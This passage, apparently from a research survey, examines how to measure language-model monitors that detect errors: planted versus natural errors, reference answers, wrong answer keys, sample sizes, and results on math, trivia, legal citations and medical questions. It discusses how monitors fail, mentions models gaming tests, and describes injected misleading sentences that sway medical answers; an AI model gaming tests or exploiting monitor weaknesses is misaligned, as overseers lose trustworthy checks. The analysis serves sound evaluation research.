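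Natural errors cluster on hard questions, so a monitor could do fairly well by flagging anything that looks difficult. Showing the monitor only the questions tests for this, by revealing whether its scores still separate right answers from wrong ones. A better design compares right and wrong answers to the same question, as Mahmud's does. Some medical test sets go further and use pairs of notes that differ by one sentence. The correct solutions in Roytburg and colleagues' two MATH sets also seem to differ, since the published figures imply that Phi-3-Mini's false-alarm rate was about 4% on one set and 12% on the other. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap in balanced accuracy to the errors.

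Planting errors also lets the experimenter choose the mix of errors, which determines much of the result. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models found contradictions and invented facts about equally well whatever the prompt. For missing steps, detection was 31% with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error, both at a false-alarm rate of 20%. The generic prompt would therefore do much worse on a test with many missing steps than on a test with none.

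Planting errors can distort the results in two other ways. First, the monitor may flag a real error that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) put five errors into each document and counted every other finding as a false positive, even if it was correct, so its precision figures are too low by an unknown amount. Second, the monitor may react to other changes made during editing. Llama 3.2 1B had a balanced accuracy of 0.400 on planted MATH errors, which means it flagged correct solutions more often than wrong ones, although it was at chance on natural errors. Gemini's edits may have changed something else that this monitor responds to, possibly length, since only about two thirds of the edited MATH solutions were within 15% of their original length. To test for this, one can have the editing model rewrite correct solutions without adding an error and see whether the monitor's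 verdicts change.

### Checking a solution that the monitor couldn't have found

Phi-3-Mini solved only 21% of the MATH problems by itself, so its balanced accuracy of 0.865 may seem surprising. But solving a problem requires getting every step right, while rejecting a solution requires finding just one step that fails. The written reasoning also supplies the method. When Roytburg and colleagues gave Phi-3-Mini the first part of a correct MATH solution and let it finish, it reached the right answer 53% of the time, averaged over excerpts of all lengths. (That somewhat overstates the help it got, since these were easier problems and the longer excerpts often contained the answer.)

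On GPQA, a model that can follow the reasoning may still be a poor monitor. Excerpts raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy there too, from 27% to 57%, but as a monitor it was barely better than guessing. Roytburg and colleagues argue that this is because graduate-level science answers depend on facts that nobody can re-derive from the reasoning. A small model can continue an argument from a false premise about as easily as from a true one.

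When a monitor can solve few of the problems itself, its solo accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects errors. All three monitors solved between 20% and 22% of the MATH problems, but their balanced accuracy on planted errors ranged from 0.400 to 0.865. It's better to test a monitor's checking directly than to rule it out because it does poorly on the task.

### What counts as an error, and whether the monitor sees the answer

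A solution can reach the right answer through a false step. Whether to count this as an error depends on what the monitor is for, and the choice affects every rate. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong final answer, 24 had a correct answer but a false step, and 130 had no error.

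The error rate is 45% if any false step counts as an error and 35% if only a wrong final answer does. Under the second definition, a monitor that identified false steps perfectly would have a false-alarm rate of 16%, because it would flag 24 of the 154 solutions labelled good. Most of the mistakes in those solutions were harmless. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the result. The argument for the correct answer failed in only two cases. Someone who just wants to keep wrong answers from users can ignore all 24. They matter more for safety monitoring, where a model can reach an acceptable result by unacceptable means, such as gaming a test.

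Eight monitors then read the solutions under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the question and the solution. In the second, they also saw the reference answer, described as unverified. In the third, the prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct and warned that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the reference answer, 0.712 when it was described as unverified, and 0.796 when it was described as correct.

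Nearly all the gain in detection came from solutions with wrong answers. On those, the certified answer raised the detection rate by 29.9 percentage points, to about 95%. Detection showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step. It fell from 52% to 44%, though the decline could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the change is −19.6 to +3.0 points).

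A one-line program that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference catches 83 of the 107 errors with no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is 0.888, compared with 0.796 for the average monitor, even though it doesn't read any of the reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the monitors false reference answers, presented as certified, and left the solutions unchanged. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong answer, the monitors flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true answer, and 38.9 points fewer than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact faulty step without a reference answer, but in 98 of them it accepted the solution when given the false one. For error-free solutions, a conflicting false answer raised the share that the monitors flagged by 58.0 points, and 83% of the new flags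 blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the study's labels showed no mistake.

I think this means a test should leave out reference answers unless the monitor will have them in deployment. If the correct answer to every question is available, a monitor is usually unnecessary. When weak and strong monitors score alike, the test may only be measuring whether they can compare answers. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B was close to guessing (0.528) and Fable 5 was the best of the eight monitors (0.844), but with the certified answer they caught 96% and 99% of the wrong-answer solutions.

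Other features of the presentation have smaller effects. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the solutions one step at a time, as a monitor would see them during generation, mean balanced accuracy was 0.614. Mahmud found that most models did better when they could compare a correct and a faulty module side by side, but a reviewer in real use has no correct version. Asking for the explanation before the verdict rather than after raised the accuracy of three models by 8 points on average. A comparison between tasks should keep these features the same.

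### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmark answer keys contain mistakes, sometimes many. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and judged the reference answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 MMLU questions to an expert review, which had found flaws in 9 of them, or 2.4%. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU's labels, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. In MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the automated audit in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) marked 26.6% of the test labels as likely errors.

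Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 5% wrong, and the answer key is wrong on 3%. The effect of the key's errors on the results depends on how the model answers those 300 questions.

In the first case, the model is as accurate on the questions with wrong keys as on the rest. It answers 285 of them correctly, but the key marks those answers wrong. The other 15 answers are wrong and almost never match the key's mistake, so they still count as errors. That makes 785 labelled errors, of which 500 are real. A perfect monitor flags only those 500, so it appears to catch 64% of errors.

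In the second case, whenever the answer key is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because the key was in its training data or because the mistake is a common misconception. Then 300 of the model's 500 errors are labeled "right". A perfect monitor flags all 500, but the test counts 300 of those correct flags as false alarms.

| | Labelled error rate | Perfect monitor: detection | Perfect monitor: false alarms | Perfect monitor: precision | Ordinary monitor: detection | Ordinary monitor: false alarms | Ordinary monitor: precision |
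|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 5.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Model answers correctly where the key is wrong | 7.9% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 34% | 5.0% | 36% |
| Model repeats the key's mistakes | 2.0% | 100% | 3.1% | 40% | 50% | 6.4% | 14% |

Real tests will fall somewhere in between. Where the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, the highest detection rate that a perfect monitor can appear to reach is

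π/(π + e(1 − π))

where e is the share of questions with a wrong key. For the same 3% of wrong keys, this is 64% when the model gets 5% of answers wrong and 96% when it gets 40% wrong. A monitor can therefore look much worse on an easy task than on a hard one purely because of bad labels. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the key for 14 of their 79 questions. Had they left it alone, a perfect monitor might have appeared to catch only about 75% of wrong answers.

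In six of the original 120 pairs in Mahmud's benchmark, the "buggy" module worked exactly like the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six mislabelled pairs accounted for half of all apparent misses. Mislabelling also made most monitors seem unusually poor at detecting bugs from one code-writing model. Before the audit, they appeared to miss 30% to 50% of those bugs, but all of these misses came from three mislabelled modules.

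The key can also be right while the grading is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but not "4.00". *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) examines database questions whose official grading rule requires results identical to the key's. Under that rule, only 54.2% of GPT-5.1's answers counted as correct, and some were rejected for writing 0.83 instead of 83%. A monitor that sensibly accepts such an answer is recorded as having missed an error.

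An easy way to find wrong answer keys is to check the questions that nearly every model gets "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys this way among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. But the error rate among questions selected this way doesn't show how common wrong keys are overall. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a model checked the keys of 612 medical questions, and its objections to 125 of them (20%) held up on a second look. Most of the 612 were chosen because leading models disagreed on them or all twelve models missed them.

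A recheck of the answer key should cover the outputs where the monitor disagrees with the key and a random sample of those where it agrees. If only the disagreements are rechecked, every correction raises the monitor's score, while outputs that both the monitor and the key got wrong still count as correct.

Labels for reasoning are much less reliable than labels for answers. Yeadon and colleagues had solutions labelled by physicists and, separately, by a debate between two language models. The two sets of labels agreed in 95.6% of cases on whether the final answer was correct, but in only 79.3% on whether the solution contained any error. When both identified a faulty step, they picked the same one about half the time. A report of a detection rate for faulty steps should therefore state how often the labellers agreed.

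### How many errors to collect

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of errors in the test set, however many good outputs surround them. Suppose a monitor catches 70%:

| Errors in the test set | Caught | 95% confidence interval | Margin on a difference between two such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 52% to 83% | ±23 points |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | ±13 points |
| 300 | 210 | 65% to 75% | ±7 points |

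The intervals use Wilson's formula instead of the more familiar one, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The familiar formula relies on the central limit theorem, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using with fewer than a few hundred data points.

With 30 errors per task, a 20-point gap in detection rates could easily be due to chance. Under the normal approximation used by *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, a test set needs about 350 errors per task to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 70% and 60%. If the answering model is wrong 5% of the time, collecting that many errors takes about 7,000 outputs per task.

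These figures assume that the errors are independent. Several answers to one question are not, because they share its wording, difficulty and answer key. If a monitor lacks a fact that the question depends on, it may well miss the error in every answer. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of outputs per question, and ρ is how correlated those outputs are in whether the monitor catches the error. If a test set has 300 errors, three from each of 100 questions, and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2. The 300 errors then carry as much information as 150 independent ones, and the interval widens from 65–75% to 62–77%. If the monitor always caught all three errors from a question or missed all three, the 300 would carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

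In practice, there is no need to estimate ρ separately. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for how outputs in the same group vary together. Yeadon and colleagues instead resampled whole questions. They drew 79 questions at random from their 79, with repeats allowed, and kept all the solutions to each question they drew. They recalculated every rate, did this 2,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling the 237 solutions one by one would have given intervals that were too narrow. These methods need a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, so a test with 300 errors from only 20 questions is still small.

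The same problem arises when several monitors read the same outputs. Mahmud's count of 504 real bugs comes from twelve models each reading the same 42 bugs. The statistical test on the pooled verdicts treats them as 504 separate comparisons, so its p-value of under 0.001 probably overstates how sure we can be that planted bugs would also be easier to detect on other designs. Results also vary with the choice of monitors. Yeadon and colleagues resampled only the physics questions, so their intervals don't account for that variation.

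## How detection changes from task to task: question answering, mathematics and law

Gorbett and Jana measured how much the task matters by testing their perplexity method with the same models on MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K. They report AUROC, so differences in error rate or threshold can't explain the gaps between datasets.

### Surprise and uncertainty

For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, Gorbett and Jana turn the monitor's token probabilities p into two suspicion scores. The first, cross-model perplexity, measures surprise at the tokens that the answering model chose:

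surprise = exp[−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The second, cross-model entropy, measures how widely the monitor spreads its probability at the same positions. Here v runs over the whole vocabulary:

uncertainty = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the answering model picks B on a four-option question, and the monitor assigns probabilities of 90% to A, 5% to B, 3% to C and 2% to D. Surprise is 1/0.05 = 20, and uncertainty is 0.43. If the answering model had picked A, surprise would be 1.1, but uncertainty would still be 0.43. When the answer is a single letter, uncertainty depends only on the question, so it can't distinguish a right choice from a wrong one.

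The idea of borrowing a second model's probabilities is a few years old. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, used them to estimate how confident GPT-4 should be on 12 question-answering datasets. On nine of the 12, this worked better than asking GPT-4 for its confidence, even though the second model was often weaker. (Their "AUC" of 80.5% for GPT-4's stated confidence is only 7 points above their random baseline, so it isn't an AUROC and can't be compared with the figures below.)

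### One method on four tasks

Gorbett and Jana used seven open models released in 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 270M, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. For each dataset, they formed 15 pairs of an answering model and a monitor (14 for TriviaQA with a supporting text). The monitor was always at least as accurate on the task as the answering model. Six pairs matched models of similar size from different developers, and in the others the answering model was small. The table gives the mean AUROC over all pairs.

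| Dataset | Token limit per answer | Answering model's own entropy | Answering model's own perplexity | Monitor's surprise | Monitor's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with text | 8 | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without text | 8 | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Surprise clearly performs best on MMLU. All the evidence about the answer is in one letter, and a monitor that can identify the right letter gives a wrong one a low probability, even when the answering model is confident. When OLMo answered and Qwen2.5 7B monitored, surprise had an AUROC of 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing (0.503).

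On TriviaQA with a supporting text, uncertainty does best. Gorbett and Jana suggest this is because free-text answers can be worded in several ways. A monitor that gives "New York City" a high probability will give "NYC" a low one, although both are right, and uncertainty is less sensitive to such differences in wording. They didn't test this explanation, and the pattern doesn't hold for all pairs. In the six pairs of similar size, uncertainty averaged 0.85 and surprise 0.61. In the eight pairs with a small answering model, surprise was slightly ahead, at 0.69 against 0.66.

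The eight-token limit may also have affected these results. Llama 3 8B answered 67% of the questions correctly without the text but only 43% with it. The text can hardly have made the model less knowledgeable, but the model may have started longer sentences that hit the limit before reaching the answer. Monitoring Llama 3 8B gave the highest AUROC for uncertainty on this dataset, 0.922, and part of that score may reflect detection of unfinished sentences rather than wrong facts.

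Without the text, neither of the monitor's scores beats the answering model's own entropy. A model's outputs often seem to show when it can't answer a trivia question, and larger models can also indicate this when asked. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the confidence that DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet stated with their TriviaQA answers had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. The test had only 99 questions, and DeepSeek answered 91% correctly, so its AUROC is based on about nine errors.

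### Why surprise works badly on worked solutions

On GSM8K, both scores are only moderately better than guessing, partly because Gemma 3 270M solved only 5% of the problems and its four pairs averaged 0.51 for surprise. Excluding its pairs raises the GSM8K mean for surprise to 0.66, but also raises the MMLU mean to 0.75.

Averaging over a long answer is a likely cause. Suppose the monitor assigns a probability of 90% to each of the 150 tokens in a solution, which gives a surprise of 1.11. If one digit is wrong and the monitor assigns it 1%, the surprise rises only to 1.14. A one-letter answer with a probability of 1% would score 100. A correct solution in slightly unusual wording, with an average token probability of 87%, would look more suspicious than the wrong one.

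Gorbett and Jana avoided dilution by scoring only the final number. Across eight pairs, the mean AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.618, although it rose in two, which suggests that dilution is not the whole problem. The drop makes sense because the monitor reads the final number after the reasoning that led to it. If the solution has already worked out that 6 × 7 = 48, then 48 is the most likely number to come next. The surprise should appear at the step where the mistake happened, and neither the average nor the final number isolates that step.

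The token limit also matters here. Llama 3 8B solved 61% of the problems within 256 tokens, whereas in Gulati and Wunder's experiment the closely related Llama 3.1 8B solved 82% within 2,048. If many of the solutions marked wrong were cut off by the limit, the text before the cutoff may be sound, which leaves little for surprise to detect.

### The same tasks with a different method

GSM8K isn't hard for every monitoring method. Gorbett and Jana also had the monitor solve each problem itself and flagged the model's answer if its final answer differed from the monitor's. Over the pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points, this method had a mean AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K, its best result of the four tasks. Its worst was 0.756 on MMLU, about the same as surprise (0.749).

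A short calculation, which assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, explains most of this. When the answering model is right, the monitor disagrees only if the monitor is wrong, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the monitor's accuracy. When the answering model is wrong, the monitor disagrees unless it makes the same mistake. Shared mistakes are rare when the answer is a free-form number or name, but on a four-option question a wrong monitor picks the same wrong letter about a third of the time. Because the monitor's verdict is yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. The table compares this prediction with the measured averages for Qwen2.5 7B as the monitor, over the same selection of pairs.

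| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B's own accuracy | Comparing answers, predicted AUROC | Comparing answers, measured AUROC | Surprise, measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA with text | 65% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA without text | 59% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 90% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The fit is surprisingly good for such a crude assumption. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces false alarms but increases shared mistakes. Here the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

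When a monitor works by solving the problem again, its accuracy on the task is a good guide to how well it will detect errors. Roytburg and colleagues found the opposite for monitors that read a solution and look for the flaw. Solving again also takes far more computation, because the monitor has to write its own solution to every problem.

One method asks the monitor whether the answer was correct and takes the probability of "yes" without letting it reason first. This barely worked, with a mean AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53 on MMLU and TriviaQA and 0.60 on GSM8K. In a separate run on eight GSM8K pairs, the mean was 0.46. The same pairs scored differently in the two runs, so the method probably depends a lot on details of the set-up.

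### What the question alone gives away

A predictor can do fairly well on some tasks without seeing the answer at all. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested this on six benchmarks, with two closed answering models and 15 smaller open models as predictors. (An early version, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, dates from 2024, so some of the answering models' results may be that old.) The procedure has three steps:

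1. Collect the answering model's answers to a set of questions and grade them.
2. Feed each question to the small model and record its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Train a probe to predict from the embedding whether the answering model got the question right.

With embeddings from Llama 3 8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU.

A probe that uses only the question can learn which topics, phrasings and kinds of question the answering model tends to get wrong. It gives correct and incorrect answers to the same question the same score, so its AUROC depends on how unevenly the errors fall across questions. Suppose a model gets 10% of the easy half of a test wrong and 50% of the hard half. A probe that only distinguishes the two halves has an AUROC of 0.74. If the model had the same 30% chance of error on every question, no predictor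 based only on the questions could do better than 0.5.

Trivia questions probably divide quite sharply into those about well-known facts and those about obscure ones. On MMLU, lucky guesses make the division less clear. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, and a probe perfectly separates the two groups. If free-text guesses are always wrong, the probe's AUROC is 1. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are right, and the AUROC falls to 0.93. This explains only a small part of the gap between 0.834 and 0.643, so MMLU errors must also be harder to predict from the question for other reasons.

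The MMLU figure is close to the 0.625 that Gorbett and Jana measured for uncertainty, which also depends only on the question when the answer is one letter. The models differ, so this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect. On TriviaQA, the probe's 0.834 is higher than the average of any score in Gorbett and Jana's main comparison, though the probe had the advantage of learning from graded answers. Even so, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia may be using only the question.

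Zhu and colleagues found that the signal was weaker on benchmarks that need more reasoning, such as SuperGPQA, and transferred poorly from one dataset to another. Moving to a new task will therefore probably require grading a new set of answers. A larger predictor wasn't reliably better, and it mattered more how well the predictor's embeddings matched the answering model's pattern of errors. A predictor can also use information about the answer. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Self-Queries* (2025) asks the answering model follow-up questions about its own output and builds the predictor from the replies.

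### Obvious and subtle errors in the same task

Results can vary as much within a task as between tasks. *Is this Citation on Point?* tests whether a monitor can tell that a legal citation doesn't support the claim it is attached to. The monitor gets the passage with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gives no page. It then answers yes or no and explains why. The planted errors come in three kinds:

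- An easy error replaces the citation with one from an unrelated document.
- A medium error replaces it with another case cited earlier in the same document, so the subject is related.
- A hard error keeps the right case and changes only the page number.

The study ran 14 configurations of 13 models on court opinions and legal briefs. The briefs have no medium errors because they came without their preceding paragraphs. The table shows six configurations, including four with models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The last column shows the d′ from the section on flag rates, calculated from hard errors and false alarms, with court opinions first.

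| Monitor | Opinions: easy | Opinions: medium | Opinions: hard | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: easy | Briefs: hard | Briefs: false alarms | d′ on hard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 99.4% | 79.6% | 50.8% | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 100.0% | 77.0% | 14.4% | 1.3 / 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% | 1.4 / 2.0 |
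| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 99.4% | 64.6% | 18.6% | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% | 1.4 / 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% | 1.4 / 2.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 caught 99% of the easy errors in court opinions and 37% of the hard ones. The prompt and the valid citations were the same in both cases, so a stricter threshold can't explain the drop.

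On the hard errors, the models often accepted a page because it dealt with the right subject. One passage quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". The altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City, and GPT-5 accepted it, inventing a similar sentence that it claimed was on the page. Most hard errors involved a word-for-word quotation. In 92% of those GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. A plain text search would have flagged those, but it would also raise false alarms wherever a lawyer had shortened or adapted a quotation.

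Ranking monitors by detection rate alone would be misleading here. GPT-4o caught the most hard errors in court opinions, but it also flagged more than a third of the valid citations, and its d′ is the lowest in the table. Opus 4.6 caught the fewest but separated good from bad citations about as well as the best models. The higher detection rates on briefs also partly reflect more false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 caught 20 percentage points more hard errors in briefs than in opinions, but its false-alarm rate more than doubled and its d′ didn't change. Still, d′ is higher on briefs for 12 of the 14 configurations, so the difference between the two kinds of document does seem real. The study suggests that briefs make narrower claims, which a wrong page contradicts more plainly, but it didn't measure this.

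These d′ values are rough. Only a minority of citations in either dataset give a page number, so the false-alarm rates come mostly from citations without one, while the hard errors are citations with a changed page number. The briefs contained 145 citations with a page number, and not all of them qualified for the test. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the intended labels in 88% of cases for opinions and 84% for briefs. A changed page number can lead to a page that also supports the claim, and the test then counts a correct acceptance as a miss.

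The study also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right subject. Detection of hard errors rose by 10 to 28 points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs, while false alarms rose by 1 to 25 points. The study concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical overall, not more selective. I think that is slightly too pessimistic, because d′ on court opinions rose for 12 of the 14 configurations, by about 0.1 to 0.3. Opus 4.6 caught 52% of hard errors, up from 37%, while its false alarms rose by one point. The conclusion is, if anything, too favourable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate tripled and whose d′ fell.

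### Which properties of a task matter

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so a gap between two of them rarely shows which property caused it. The evidence for six likely candidates varies a good deal:

- How subtle the errors are. The legal study tested this directly, by planting different errors in the same kind of document.
- Whether a source is at hand. TriviaQA with and without the text is a partial test. Ten pairs of models appear in both versions, and on those, adding the text lowered the AUROC of surprise from 0.76 to 0.66 and that of uncertainty from 0.74 to 0.70. But the text also changed which answers were wrong, so the remaining errors may simply have been harder to spot. The legal monitors always had the source, and still missed many errors.
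- Short or long answers. Dilution is a plausible reason why surprise does badly on long answers, but scoring only the final number didn't help on average. A method that compares final answers isn't affected by length in this way.
- Multiple choice or free text. Lucky guesses and shared wrong letters must make some difference to certain methods, as the calculations above show. None of these studies put the same questions in both forms.
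- Recall or derivation. On TriviaQA, surprise worked better the further the monitor's accuracy was above the answering model's (a correlation of 0.63), perhaps because a monitor can't recognise a wrong fact unless it knows the right one. MMLU and GSM8K showed no clear trend. This is only suggestive, because there were about a dozen pairs and they shared many of the same models.
- Whether checking is easier than solving. This would explain why Phi-3-Mini could check MATH solutions that it couldn't have found, but not GPQA ones. Roytburg and colleagues compared existing datasets, which differ in other ways too.

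A proper test of one of these properties would change only that property. To test the effect of multiple choice, one could remove the options from a set of questions and collect new answers from the same models. To test the effect of a source text, one could collect answers from models that do not see it, then have the monitor judge the same errors with and without the text.

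## Medical exams, clinical calculations and clinical notes

In studies from 2026, detection rates for medical outputs range from under 10% to 100%. These rates come from three very different tasks: judging whether something influenced a model's answer to an exam question, checking a calculation, and finding an error in a clinical note.

### Exam answers swayed by misleading context

Medical AI systems often work from patient records or retrieved documents, which can contain mistakes. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) imitated this by adding one misleading sentence to multiple-choice exam questions. The sentence either gave a made-up clinical fact that supported a wrong option or stated that the option was correct ("The correct answer is D").

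The bare assertion caused more errors than the made-up fact. On MedMisQA, whose name suggests that its questions come from MedQA, GPT-5.4 answered 89.6% of questions correctly without the sentence, 80.0% with the made-up fact and 54.0% with the assertion. Across all 8,627 questions, the three answering models chose the targeted wrong option 5% to 12% of the time without the sentence and 49% to 73% with the assertion.

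The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. It read the original question, without the misleading sentence, and either the answering model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering) or its final response. It then gave a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it was that something outside the case had influenced the answer. It was supposed to flag answers that matched the option in the misleading sentence. The good outputs were answers, right or wrong, to the same 1,153 questions asked without the misleading sentence.

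| Text that the monitor read | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms | AUROC with guidance | Detection at 5%, with guidance | Detection at 1%, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, trace | 0.76 | 18% | 2% | 0.73 | 41% | 29% |
| R1-14B, response | 0.76 | 18% | 3% | 0.78 | 32% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b, trace | 0.89 | 46% | 9% | 0.95 | 78% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b, response | 0.73 | 9% | 1% | 0.72 | 23% | 4% |
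| GPT-5.4, response | 0.72 | 11% | 2% | 0.72 | 19% | 4% |

(R1-14B is a small open model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.4 has no row for its trace because OpenAI doesn't release it.)

The guidance was a list of warning signs in the monitor's prompt, such as an appeal to a source that isn't in the case or a conclusion that the reasoning doesn't support. Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the list after studying the same data, so the detection rate on new questions would probably be lower than 78%. On R1-14B's traces, guidance more than doubled the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate even though the AUROC fell slightly, another example of AUROC being a poor guide to performance at low false-alarm rates.

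Swayed answers were harder to catch when the text never mentioned the misleading sentence. In all ten combinations of text and prompt, AUROCs were 0.05 to 0.22 lower for these texts than for texts that did mention it. This explains part of the trace's advantage, because only 2% of gpt-oss-120b's swayed traces left the sentence out, compared with 62% of its responses. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, so if the responses had mentioned the sentence as often as the traces did, their AUROC would have been about 0.78 instead of 0.73. The traces still reached 0.89, so they must contain other useful evidence.

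Without guidance, the monitor caught a higher share of gpt-oss-120b's answers when they were swayed by an assertion (58%) than when they were swayed by a made-up fact (28%). For R1-14B, the order was reversed, with 14% caught for assertions and 23% for made-up facts. The threshold was the same for both kinds of misleading sentence within each model, so it can't explain the reversal.

Two features of the design affect these rates. The monitor saw a clean copy of the question, so a made-up fact in the answer stood out. A hospital's monitor might have only the same faulty record as the answering model, and would then probably catch fewer such answers. On the other hand, some of the "swayed" answers may not have been swayed, since the models sometimes chose the targeted option without prompting. If they did so as often on these 1,153 questions as on the full set, unswayed answers would make up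 12% to 16% of those the monitor was supposed to flag.

When no misleading sentence was present, the monitor's scores barely separated wrong medical answers from right ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61. It should behave this way, because its prompt was about outside influence and the guidance explicitly excluded ordinary medical mistakes. A detection rate of 46% or 78% here therefore doesn't measure how many ordinary mistakes a monitor would find in answers to medical exams.

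### Checking calculations

Hospital physicists calculate how long to run a radiation beam, how much shielding a treatment room needs and how much radiation an organ receives, and a second person normally checks the work. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests whether language models can do this checking. A program draws realistic inputs, computes the correct answer from the relevant protocol and writes it up as a colleague's worksheet. It plants one error in half of the worksheets. The monitor gets the inputs and either the whole worksheet or only the final result, and has to classify the work as correct or incorrect. Small rounding differences don't count as errors.

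Nusrat ran 12 models in October 2026, most of them on 150 faulty and 150 correct calculations in each format. She ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on half as many because of their cost. The last two columns of the table apply the precision formula to a workplace where 1% of calculations are wrong.

| Monitor | Own calculations correct | Worksheet: detection | Worksheet: false alarms | Result only: detection | Result only: false alarms | Precision, worksheet | Precision, result only |
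|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 43% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 96.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 2.0% | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.3% | 4.0% | 43% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.3% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 98.7% | 10.7% | 33% | 9% |
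| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 94.7% | 12.0% | 21% | 7% |
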